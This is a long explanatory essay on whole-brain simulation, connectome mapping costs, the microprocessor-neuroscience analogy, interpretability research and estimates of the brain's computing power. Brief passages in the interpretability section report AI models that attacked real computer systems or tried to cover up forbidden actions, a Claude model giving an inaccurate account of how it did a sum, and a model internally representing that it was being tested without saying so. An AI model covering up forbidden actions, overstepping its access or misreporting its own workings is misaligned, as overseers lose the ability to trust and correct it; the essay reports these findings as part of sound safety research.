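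The wiring map wasn't enough because it doesn't describe how each neuron responds to its input. Most of the worm's neurons don't seem to produce spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, depending on the cell's ion channels, the pores that let charge in and out. Researchers had electrical recordings for only a few kinds of channel, so the OpenWorm team filled in the rest with data from other species.

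Randi and colleagues tested how well the wiring predicts the signals. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and watched the other neurons for a rise in calcium, which accompanies activity. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They then ran the same experiment on a simulation based on the connectome. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one, but across all pairs the simulation predicted the size of the response less accurately than guessing the average every time would have (R² was below zero).

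Unknown synapse strengths explained only part of the mismatch. When the researchers let a computer choose the best strength and sign for every wired connection, the fit improved but stayed poor. They also tested mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. Signals in these worms matched the wiring slightly better than signals in healthy ones, as you would expect if some of a healthy worm's signals travel outside the synapses. Some of those signals arrived in less than a second, so they are not just slow changes in the worm's overall state. The worms could not move, though, and a crawling worm's signals may differ.

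### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fly map led to a much more successful model almost at once. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons, all of which obey the same simple rule. Each neuron has a voltage, v, that rests at −52 millivolts (mV) and drifts back there when nothing happens. It also has an input, g, which fades within a few milliseconds:

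dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

When a neuron fires, the input to each neuron it connects to jumps by n × W, where n is the number of synapses between them. The jump is positive if the first neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. If a neuron's voltage reaches −45 mV, it fires, goes back to −52 mV and can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Modellers call this a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron.

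The model's only free parameter was W, the effect of one synapse; the other numbers came from earlier measurements and models. Shiu and colleagues set W to 0.275 mV because that value gave a sensible response to sugar in MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. A resting neuron fires when its voltage rises by 7 mV. Because the input fades while the voltage is still rising, a single spike from another neuron raises it by at most about 0.16 × n × W, where n is the number of synapses connecting the two. One spike is therefore enough only if the pair shares at least about 160 synapses. Most connected pairs have far fewer, so a neuron in the model usually fires only when several inputs arrive close together.

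When the researchers activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every run. They then shuffled the connection weights, keeping the same mix of strong and weak ones, and MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs. The result depended on the fly's actual wiring. The test is easy to pass, though, because shuffling leaves little of the feeding circuit intact.

### Checking the model against living flies

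A harder test involved 106 types of neuron in and around the fly's feeding centre. The researchers bred flies in which red light switched on one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. They compared the results with the model's predictions for the same types:

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| **Model predicted that it would** | 10 | 1 |
| **Model predicted that it would not** | 4 | 91 |

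The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, an accuracy of 95.3%. Answering "no" every time would have given an accuracy of 86.8%, because 92 of the types have nothing to do with lifting the proboscis. The model found 10 of the 14 types that do lift it, a sensitivity of 71%. The most impressive result is that 10 of its 11 positive predictions were correct, since 11 types picked at random would include only one or two of the right ones.

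The model also led to some discoveries. Researchers had thought that the taste neurons known as Ir94e attracted flies to weak salt. In the simulation, these neurons made MN9 fire less. When Shiu and colleagues switched them on in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often for weak sugar water but still extended it for strong sugar water, as the model had predicted.

Another prediction could not have come from counting synapses. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group strongly excited that neuron, and recordings from flies showed the same. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's signal, but nobody has yet tested this explanation in a fly.

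The model's mistakes reflect what the map leaves out. It missed a neuron called Phantom, which is probably inhibitory and seems to work by silencing another inhibitory neuron. The simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect. The model also missed Usnea, a neuron that real flies need for feeding. Usnea probably works through a neuropeptide, because when the researchers disabled only Usnea's copy of a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea were switched off.

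Errors about which neurons excite and which inhibit could do more damage than an error in W. When the researchers changed W by 30% in either direction and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, the model still got at least 85% of the 164 predictions they could check right, compared with 91% before. The chemical glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, but the model treats it as always inhibitory. When the researchers made it excitatory, the share of false alarms on the 106 types rose from 1% to 16%, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

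The fly and worm results are compatible. Most of the fly tests checked only whether a neuron would respond, in two well-studied circuits that run from a sense organ to a simple movement. Randi and colleagues tested the size of the response across most of the worm's head. Shiu and colleagues expect their fly model to do badly in circuits that rely on neuropeptides or constant background inhibition.

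### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its antennae and eats, next to a flickering picture of its brain. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced it in a post titled *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious and makes clear that many of the parts did not come from the wiring.

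| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections in the brain | The measured connectome |
| Behavior of each neuron | The simple firing rule of Shiu and colleagues |
| Vision | A separate model of the fly's visual system, with little effect on what the fly does |
| Body | An existing simulation with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Link from brain to body | A few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain, with effects that engineers set by hand |
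| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |

Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the virtual body's senses to the brain model and commands from the model back to the body. If dust settles on the antennae, touch neurons there activate the grooming circuit, and a controller moves the front legs. The brain model can make the body walk, steer it and set its speed, but it doesn't coordinate the six legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, coordinate the legs, and Eon's model includes none of them.

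*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if a short script, with rules such as "if dust, groom", replaced the connectome. This is a good objection to the video as evidence. It doesn't count against the 2024 model, whose feeding and grooming circuits Eon reused, because Shiu and colleagues had tested those circuits on living flies.

Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made the same point by connecting a simulation of the worm's connectome to a fly's virtual body and training a network between them until the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so none of its wiring can be for walking like a fly. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory wants modellers to check whether a randomly connected network would behave the same way. The 2024 study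 included such a check on the brain model, but Eon's account reports none for the brain model and body together. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that Eon's virtual fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

Neither of the announced accuracy figures measures how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one. Andregg credited the uploaded fly with "91% behavior accuracy", but in the 2024 paper 91% is the share of 164 predictions that agreed with experiments on living flies. Those predictions came from the brain model without a body. Most concerned the 106 types of neuron, where "no" was usually the right answer, and the model was right on 84% of the rest. Another announcement, reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, says that the 2024 model predicted movement with 95% accuracy. Troitsky Variant could not find that figure in the paper. It probably comes from the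 101 correct answers out of 106. By mid-October, Eon had still not published a peer-reviewed paper on the virtual fly.

### A map that reaches the legs

Eon's map stopped at the neck, which was part of its difficulty. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published on September 3, maps a male fly's brain and nerve cord in one piece. The map contains about 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human work, even with AI doing most of the tracing, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour for each neuron.

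Maps of both sexes also let researchers look for the wiring behind a known difference in behavior. Just under 5% of the neurons in the male fly's brain either exist only in males or differ between the sexes, mostly in regions that deal with decisions. The neurons for sensing and moving are largely the same. This narrows the search for the cause of male courtship, for example, but researchers still have to switch the neurons on and off in living flies to learn what they do.

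With the nerve cord included, modellers no longer have to invent the whole route from the brain to the muscles. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026) tests such a model without training its connections. The researchers picked 15 pathways with known roles in behavior and wrote down the criteria for success before running the tests. They also put the model in a virtual body and let it forage. When they replayed the same motor commands without sensory feedback, the fly reached only 2% of the sources it was looking for, so it had been reacting to its surroundings rather than just repeating fixed movements. To make it learn to avoid an odor, they used a rule by which dopamine weakens certain synapses. The map doesn't include such rules or the muscles, so modellers have to get both from other experiments.

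### What a mouse would cost

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, about 400 times as many as the male fly. Proofreading them at half an hour each would take about 17,500 years of human work. This is an underestimate, because a mouse's neurons are larger and branch more than a fly's. The largest piece of mouse brain with a dense map is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons.

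Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares two estimates for mapping the wiring of a whole mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated that the images would cost $200 million to $300 million and the proofreading $7 billion to $21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would need to run continuously for about five years, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. The newer estimate is $100 million and about five years.

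Three advances account for most of the difference:

- Expansion microscopy soaks the tissue in a gel that swells to twenty times its original size, so that cheaper and faster light microscopes can see the fibres.
- Protein barcodes give each neuron its own combination of proteins, which shows up as a distinct colour and lets software match pieces of the same cell across a gap.
- PATHFINDER, an AI program from Google, traces neurons more accurately and raises the speed of proofreading to about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour.

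At that last rate, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would still need more than 7 million hours of proofreading, so the new estimate also depends on the barcodes removing much of that work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm to roughly $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. Doing it for $100 million would require a cost of about $1.40 a neuron, another seventyfold drop. This may happen, since the cost has already fallen more than a hundredfold, but nobody has yet used the new methods on a whole mouse brain.

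Simulations have grown much faster than maps. In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications reported a simulation of the entire mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The neurons were far more detailed than those in the fly model, with branches simulated in sections. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute. But a program generated the individual connections from statistics about cell types and regions, because nobody has a map of the real ones. The simulation also lacked learning and most chemical modulation. It can help researchers study how activity such as a seizure might spread, but they shouldn't expect it to contain the skills of any particular mouse.

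Eon nevertheless plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's behavior by copying its parts and their connections. Even on the newer estimate, mapping the brain alone would take more than twice as long as Eon has allowed for the whole project.

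### The limit for human brains

A 2024 model from Fudan University in Shanghai had already simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain contains, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It used about 14,000 graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once, and ran at 1/120 of real speed. Its activity resembled a resting person's brain scans in some respects, and it responded to pictures.

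Its wiring was mostly guesswork. The team scanned one of the researchers with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which shows the large bundles of fibres between regions but not single neurons, and a program filled in the connections. The program gave each neuron fewer than 600 synapses on average, which Asimov Press puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The largest piece of human cortex mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. It has about 16,000 neurons, and when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully proofread 104 of them.

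Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues therefore argue in a 2026 review that measurement, not computing power, limits how faithful a model of a human brain can be. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes the review. A simulation with billions of neurons is only as good as the data that determine how those neurons connect and respond, and most of these data don't exist. Electron microscopy needs dead tissue, so nobody can use it to follow a brain as it learns. Zhang and colleagues expect future models to combine detailed maps of small pieces with statistics for larger areas and MRI scans of the whole brain.

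Part of their argument applies only to what they call a digital twin, a model of one living person that changes as the person does. A map of one dead brain could be enough for someone who wanted to know how human brains work in general. But mapping its 86 billion neurons would still cost about $120 billion at $1.40 each, the hoped-for price for the mouse, and the images would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion one-terabyte disks.

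Computing power is also a limit, since the Fudan model ran slowly even with simple neurons and missing synapses. Still, computers are easier to improve than recordings. Researchers can record from about a million of a mouse's neurons at once, roughly 1% of its brain. No one has recorded from more than 90% of the neurons at once in any animal, including the worm. Recordings must be made while the brain is alive and working, without damaging it, whereas researchers can take as long as they need to map preserved dead tissue.

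Zanichelli and colleagues hope to get around this by learning, in small animals, how to infer what a neuron does from its structure. In an encouraging example, a team from Janelia and the University of Tübingen modeled part of the fly's visual system. They fixed the connections among 64 types of neuron according to the connectome and left 734 other parameters to be set by training. They assumed the circuit's job was to detect motion and trained the model to do that. The model then predicted the neurons' activity without using any recordings of it, as Janelia Research Campus' *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome* explains, and its predictions agreed with about 25 earlier studies. The method needs a complete map of the circuit and a good guess about its task, and researchers have neither for most of the human cortex.

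## Would complete data be enough to understand a brain?

If neuroscientists had a map of every connection in a brain, knew how each neuron responds to its input, and could record every neuron at once, they would still have to work out what the brain does with its parts. Nobody has data this complete for a brain, but researchers do have it for some machines, and have tried to use it to work out what those machines do with their parts.

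### A processor in place of an animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 had photographed the chip through a microscope and traced the wiring of its 3,510 main transistors, which are electrical switches. Their map is good enough to run the original games in simulation. The simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes a second. Jonas and Kording studied three "behaviors": starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

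They chose a processor because people already know how it works, so they could check each result against the right answer. An engineering student can explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory and that a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. If the instruction is to add, the arithmetic unit adds two numbers, and the result goes into a register, which stores a single number, or back to memory. Then the chip fetches the next instruction. The student can also explain that the adder is made of one-bit adders, each built from a few logic gates, which are each built from a few transistors. No transistor is specific to one game, because the games are lists of instructions that the console reads from a cartridge.

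### What the standard methods found

Jonas and Kording started with the chip's wiring, using a program that groups parts by their pattern of connections. It sorted the transistors around three registers into several types. Some stored a bit between clock ticks, some reversed a signal, and some controlled the registers' access to shared wires. In a brain, these groups would look like cell types. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups revealed little about how the processor computes.

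Next they damaged the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) By the usual logic of brain damage studies, some of the 186 would be "Donkey Kong transistors". But damage to a part that does the same job in every game could stop just one of them. Suppose one game only ever adds pairs such as 8 + 5 while it starts up, and another adds 9 + 5. The chip adds in binary, where 8 + 5 (1000 + 0101) needs no carrying but 9 + 5 (1001 + 0101) does. If damage stops the adder from carrying, the first sum still comes out as 13, but the second comes out as 12 instead of 14, so only the second game fails.

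Physiologists often characterise a neuron by its tuning curve, which shows how its firing rate changes with some feature of the world. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and compared its spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single peak like those in textbooks. None of the five they showed was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

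Four other methods looked at many transistors together:

| Method | Result | Why it was little help |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs were almost unrelated, but the whole group was far from independent, as in real neurons | The transistors interact in a very simple way, which the statistics don't reveal |
| Average activity of each region, similar to a brain scan | Each region had its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
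| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity | Registers influenced the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall there was no influence the other way | Influence runs both ways |
| Summarising all 3,510 signals with six | Some of the six matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip processes information |

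Several of these results were true, and many looked surprisingly like results from brains. None led to the student's explanation.

### Is the comparison fair?

A brain is very different from a processor. It evolved, its parts are noisy and work in parallel, and a typical neuron has thousands of inputs, while a transistor has very few. Jonas and Kording therefore advise caution about generalising from the chip to the brain, but they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip is small, it always responds in the same way, and the experimenter can reach every part.

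Tuning curves and regional averages may be more informative in a brain than on a chip, because neighbouring neurons often do related jobs. Jonas and Kording accept that this could be argued, though they suspect that brain areas are less uniform than they look. Tuning curves have worked in vision, where Hubel and Wiesel used them to find edge-detecting cells. Researchers later found similar detectors in trained networks.

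The choice of task is a more serious weakness. Starting a game uses most of the processor's functions at once. If the chip had just repeated one addition, damage that spoiled the result would have pointed towards the adder. Jonas and Kording agree, but reply that neuroscientists have the same problem, because it is extremely hard to find a behavior that needs only one brain function.

A good hypothesis can partly make up for this. In Chris Miall's experiment on the cerebellum, the researchers already knew which mistake to look for because they started with the idea of a forward model. A hypothesis helps with chips too. In 2013 the engineer Ken Shirriff used Visual6502's images to trace how the 6502 detects that a sum is too large to store, down to the individual transistors. He had the same wiring map as Jonas and Kording, but he was looking for a circuit that he knew had to be there. Jonas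 and Kording likewise write in their paper that they could have searched for adders if they had known the processor contained them.

So complete data about the chip are enough for someone who knows what kind of thing to look for. The experiment suggests that large data sets and routine analysis won't produce the explanation by themselves. Collecting the data was still necessary, because the chip couldn't have been simulated without its wiring map. For most of the brain, nobody yet knows what the equivalents of adders are. Jonas and Kording think people may eventually guess them if the brain is simple enough, but may never do so otherwise.

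### Artificial networks as a second test

Artificial neural networks are closer to brains in some relevant ways, since they work in parallel and get their structure from learning rather than from a designer. Researchers can repeat any task exactly, and can read and alter every parameter and every activation (the number a unit outputs for a given input). In Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, calls a network a "glass box" because everything inside is visible but nobody yet knows what it means.

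Researchers in a field called interpretability try to find out how AI models work internally. In an interview for O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen of the AI company Anthropic compared this work to studying a mouse. His team looks for parts of a model that respond in particular situations, then switches them off to see what the model can no longer do.

This has produced some real explanations. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated that the answer was near 92, and another calculated that its last digit must be 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in schools. A language model's description of its own method can evidently be as unreliable as a person's. Inc. Russia reported this mismatch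 along with the team's finding that when Claude writes a poem, it picks its rhymes in advance and builds the line towards them.

Each of these explanations covers one small skill. Researchers had hoped to explain whole networks by finding out what each unit stands for, but many units seemed to stand for several unrelated things. The most famous example was a unit in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few units stores each concept as a combination of them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a small example. Units 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread", so unit 1 fires for both cats and chairs. Three units form only three pairs, but 100 units form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950.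 The code works if most concepts are absent most of the time, but breaks down if too many are present at once. A cat on a chair, for example, would activate all three units and so also suggest bread.

From 2023, researchers trained additional networks to find such combinations, which they called features. This went well at first, but then different teams analysing the same model found different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" turned out to respond to vaguely religious text and sometimes to unrelated text. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the features generally did no better than simpler methods.

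### Are single units readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on single units too early. He had helped establish the older view, but he now thinks the cat-and-car unit detects V shapes. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model developed in China, about 90% of units have one main job, 7% have two related ones and 2–4% remain unexplained. He counts a unit's positive and negative outputs separately. Many of the apparent mixtures seem to come from what a unit learned earlier. One unit first learned to detect "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy".

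In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of units in GPT-2 XL, a different and much older model. He has since retested that model with newer tools and found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 units, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Comparing 1.7% with 70% is fairer than comparing it with 90%, because both figures come from the same model, and the increase suggests that much of the earlier difficulty came from the tools. The figures still depend on how broadly a researcher defines "one meaning".

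Stricter tests have partly supported him. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, had AI agents write a short description of each unit in another Qwen model. A second model used the description to judge whether the unit would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. However, the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a similar subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a unit off and replaced its output with one simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that they considered repairable.

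In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what units add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A unit added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Each fact was spread across units, so the researchers usually had to change many of them to make the model get that fact wrong. But those units mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still interpret how it was represented.

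Even a perfect description of every unit would leave a lot to explain. Every transistor in the 6502 has a simple and complete description, but those descriptions were not enough to find the adder. Larger models also use more units at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units had to stay active in 23 models to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

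Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, because a unit that looks harmless may do something quite different in combination with others. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reported that he called Cammarata's essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata expects the combinations to get easier, because understanding each unit narrows down what its neighbours can be doing. Nobody has yet shown this for a whole language model, even though researchers have all the data.

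### Two laboratories change their aims

Google DeepMind's team had given up on ambitious reverse-engineering by December 2025, when it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it would work directly on practical safety problems. Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. It used to aim to fully understand a model's mechanisms, by breaking the model into readable components and describing how they interact. It now focuses more on work that it expects to help with safety within 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3.

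Urgency is much of the reason for the change. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. The change is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that full explanation is impossible. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from the other side of the debate, argues for continuing to pursue full explanation and suggests that better measures of progress could lead to a fully interpretable GPT-1, a 2018 model that is tiny by current standards.

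Anthropic now uses a method that translates activations into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Both score higher when the reconstruction is closer. When the researchers examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which its activations represented that it was being tested, though its output didn't mention this. The training score doesn't measure whether a description is true, so the researchers checked such findings with other methods. Even an accurate description can show what a model represents without showing how the model arrived at that representation.

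### Predicting, reproducing and explaining

Understanding the brain can mean predicting what it will do, reproducing what it does, or explaining how it does it. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) imagines researchers who measure the heat from 25 working computers and 25 with broken disk controllers. They can then diagnose the same fault in other computers, but they still don't know how a computer works. Prediction can even be better without an explanation. When Shone and Dunlap used readable units to detect harmful text, the units usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

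Reproducing a system doesn't require an explanation either. Brown repeats a remark attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman, that if we can't recreate something, perhaps we have not understood it, but the converse doesn't follow. The simulated 6502 runs Donkey Kong correctly, and it would do so even if the person who copied the wiring had never heard of an adder. A perfect emulation of a brain could likewise behave like the original and be just as mysterious, though it would be much easier to experiment on.

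An explanation identifies the problem each part solves and how the parts work together, which helps people repair the system, redesign it or work out how it would behave under new conditions. But it may not be enough to build the system or predict its behavior. Physicists explained in the 1930s how the sun produces its energy, and there is still no commercial fusion power plant. Meteorologists know the equations that govern the air but can't forecast whether it will rain on a particular day two months from now.

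Building AI is easier than emulating a brain because the machine needs only the same ability as a person. It doesn't have to copy any particular brain or make the same mistakes. Developers need a suitable network, training data, a measure of error and enough computing power. They trained networks to recognise photographs and prove theorems without being able to explain how the networks did it, let alone how people do. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares this to the steam engine, which worked long before thermodynamics explained it.

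Explanations can still help developers when training fails. For instance, physiologists know how people use touch to adjust their grip, so they can tell robot developers what information video recordings lack.

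## How much computing power does the brain use?

The brain is the only working example from which developers can estimate how much computing power a machine needs to be as capable as a person. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as 2.5 × 3.1. A computer's speed is the number of FLOPs it does per second, or FLOP/s. Neurons collect charge and release chemicals instead of performing FLOPs, so nobody can count a brain's operations the way engineers count a chip's.

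The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends almost entirely on the level of detail. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated anywhere from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for a model of every molecule. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith asked the more useful question of how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task a brain can do.

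Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. You can try to work out how many bricks would replace the steel. If you succeed, that many bricks will be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

### Scaling up the retina

Moravec started with the retina, because engineers had programs that did something similar. In the version he published in 1998, each of the retina's million output fibres reports an edge or a movement at one spot about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such report:

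1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and got 10¹⁴. (An instruction is not exactly a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters in an estimate this rough.)

Both steps are open to question. The retina does more than detect edges and movement, and neural networks that predict its output more fully need something like 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The multiplier could be anything from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Carlsmith gets 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain using Moravec's figure for the retina, and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ using the figures for the neural networks.

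### Counting spikes

Carlsmith trusts another approach more, which he calls the mechanistic method. Since neurons influence one another mainly through spikes, a program that reproduced the effect of every spike should be able to do what the neurons do together. Its cost is:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The human brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. The average spike rate is less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used 100 as the average. But Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and he estimated the average in the cortex at 0.16. Recordings often give higher rates than his, perhaps because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second.

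In the simplest account, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. A fuller account also tracks how the effect grows and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar put the cost of this at 40 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100, to leave room for complications. Changing one input at a time shows which matters most:

| Synapses | Spikes per second | FLOP per spike | Total FLOP/s |
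|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| **10¹⁵** | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁴ | **1** | 1 | 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | **100** | 10¹⁵ |
| **10¹⁵** | **1** | **100** | 10¹⁷ |

The total varies by a factor of 10,000, and the number of FLOPs per spike accounts for a factor of 100. Better knowledge of what a synapse does would therefore help more than a better count of synapses. The limits are not firm either. An average of ten spikes a second would raise the top figure to 10¹⁸, as would updating every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, even at one FLOP per update.

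The program also has to work out when each neuron fires. Neurons are at least a thousand times rarer than synapses, so this looks like a small extra cost. But the program may have to check each neuron every millisecond, while a typical synapse may go several seconds without a spike. The cost again depends on the detail:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
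| Unit in an artificial network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Simple spiking neuron, like those in the fly simulation | 5,000–13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |

These estimates span the same range as the estimate for the synapses, so including them leaves the total at roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thinks learning fits within this range too, partly because many of the changes involved are slow, though he is less sure of this. He also expects the brain's other signals, such as drifting neuropeptides, to add little. In the worm, those signals helped make the wiring a poor guide to activity, but a slow signal that reaches many cells at once can have a large effect and still take few operations to compute.

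### Three other methods

The functional method, which Moravec used, starts with a program that does the job of one part of the brain. Carlsmith applied it to the visual cortex. The image network EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10⁹ FLOP to label a photograph. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, which would take the network 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumes that truly matching people would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that this kind of task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10¹² by those shares of the brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other assumptions give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith calls the inputs to this estimate "very made-up".

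A second approach looks for an upper limit in the brain's energy use, which is about 20 watts. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts can pay for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. A FLOP on an ordinary computer erases bits, and if each one erases about eight, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could do about 10²¹ FLOP/s. The brain could in principle get around this limit, because it need not work in FLOPs, and physics seems to allow complicated computations that erase very few bits. Carlsmith nevertheless doubts that matching the brain takes more, since most of the experts he asked about it thought the brain operates far below the limit.

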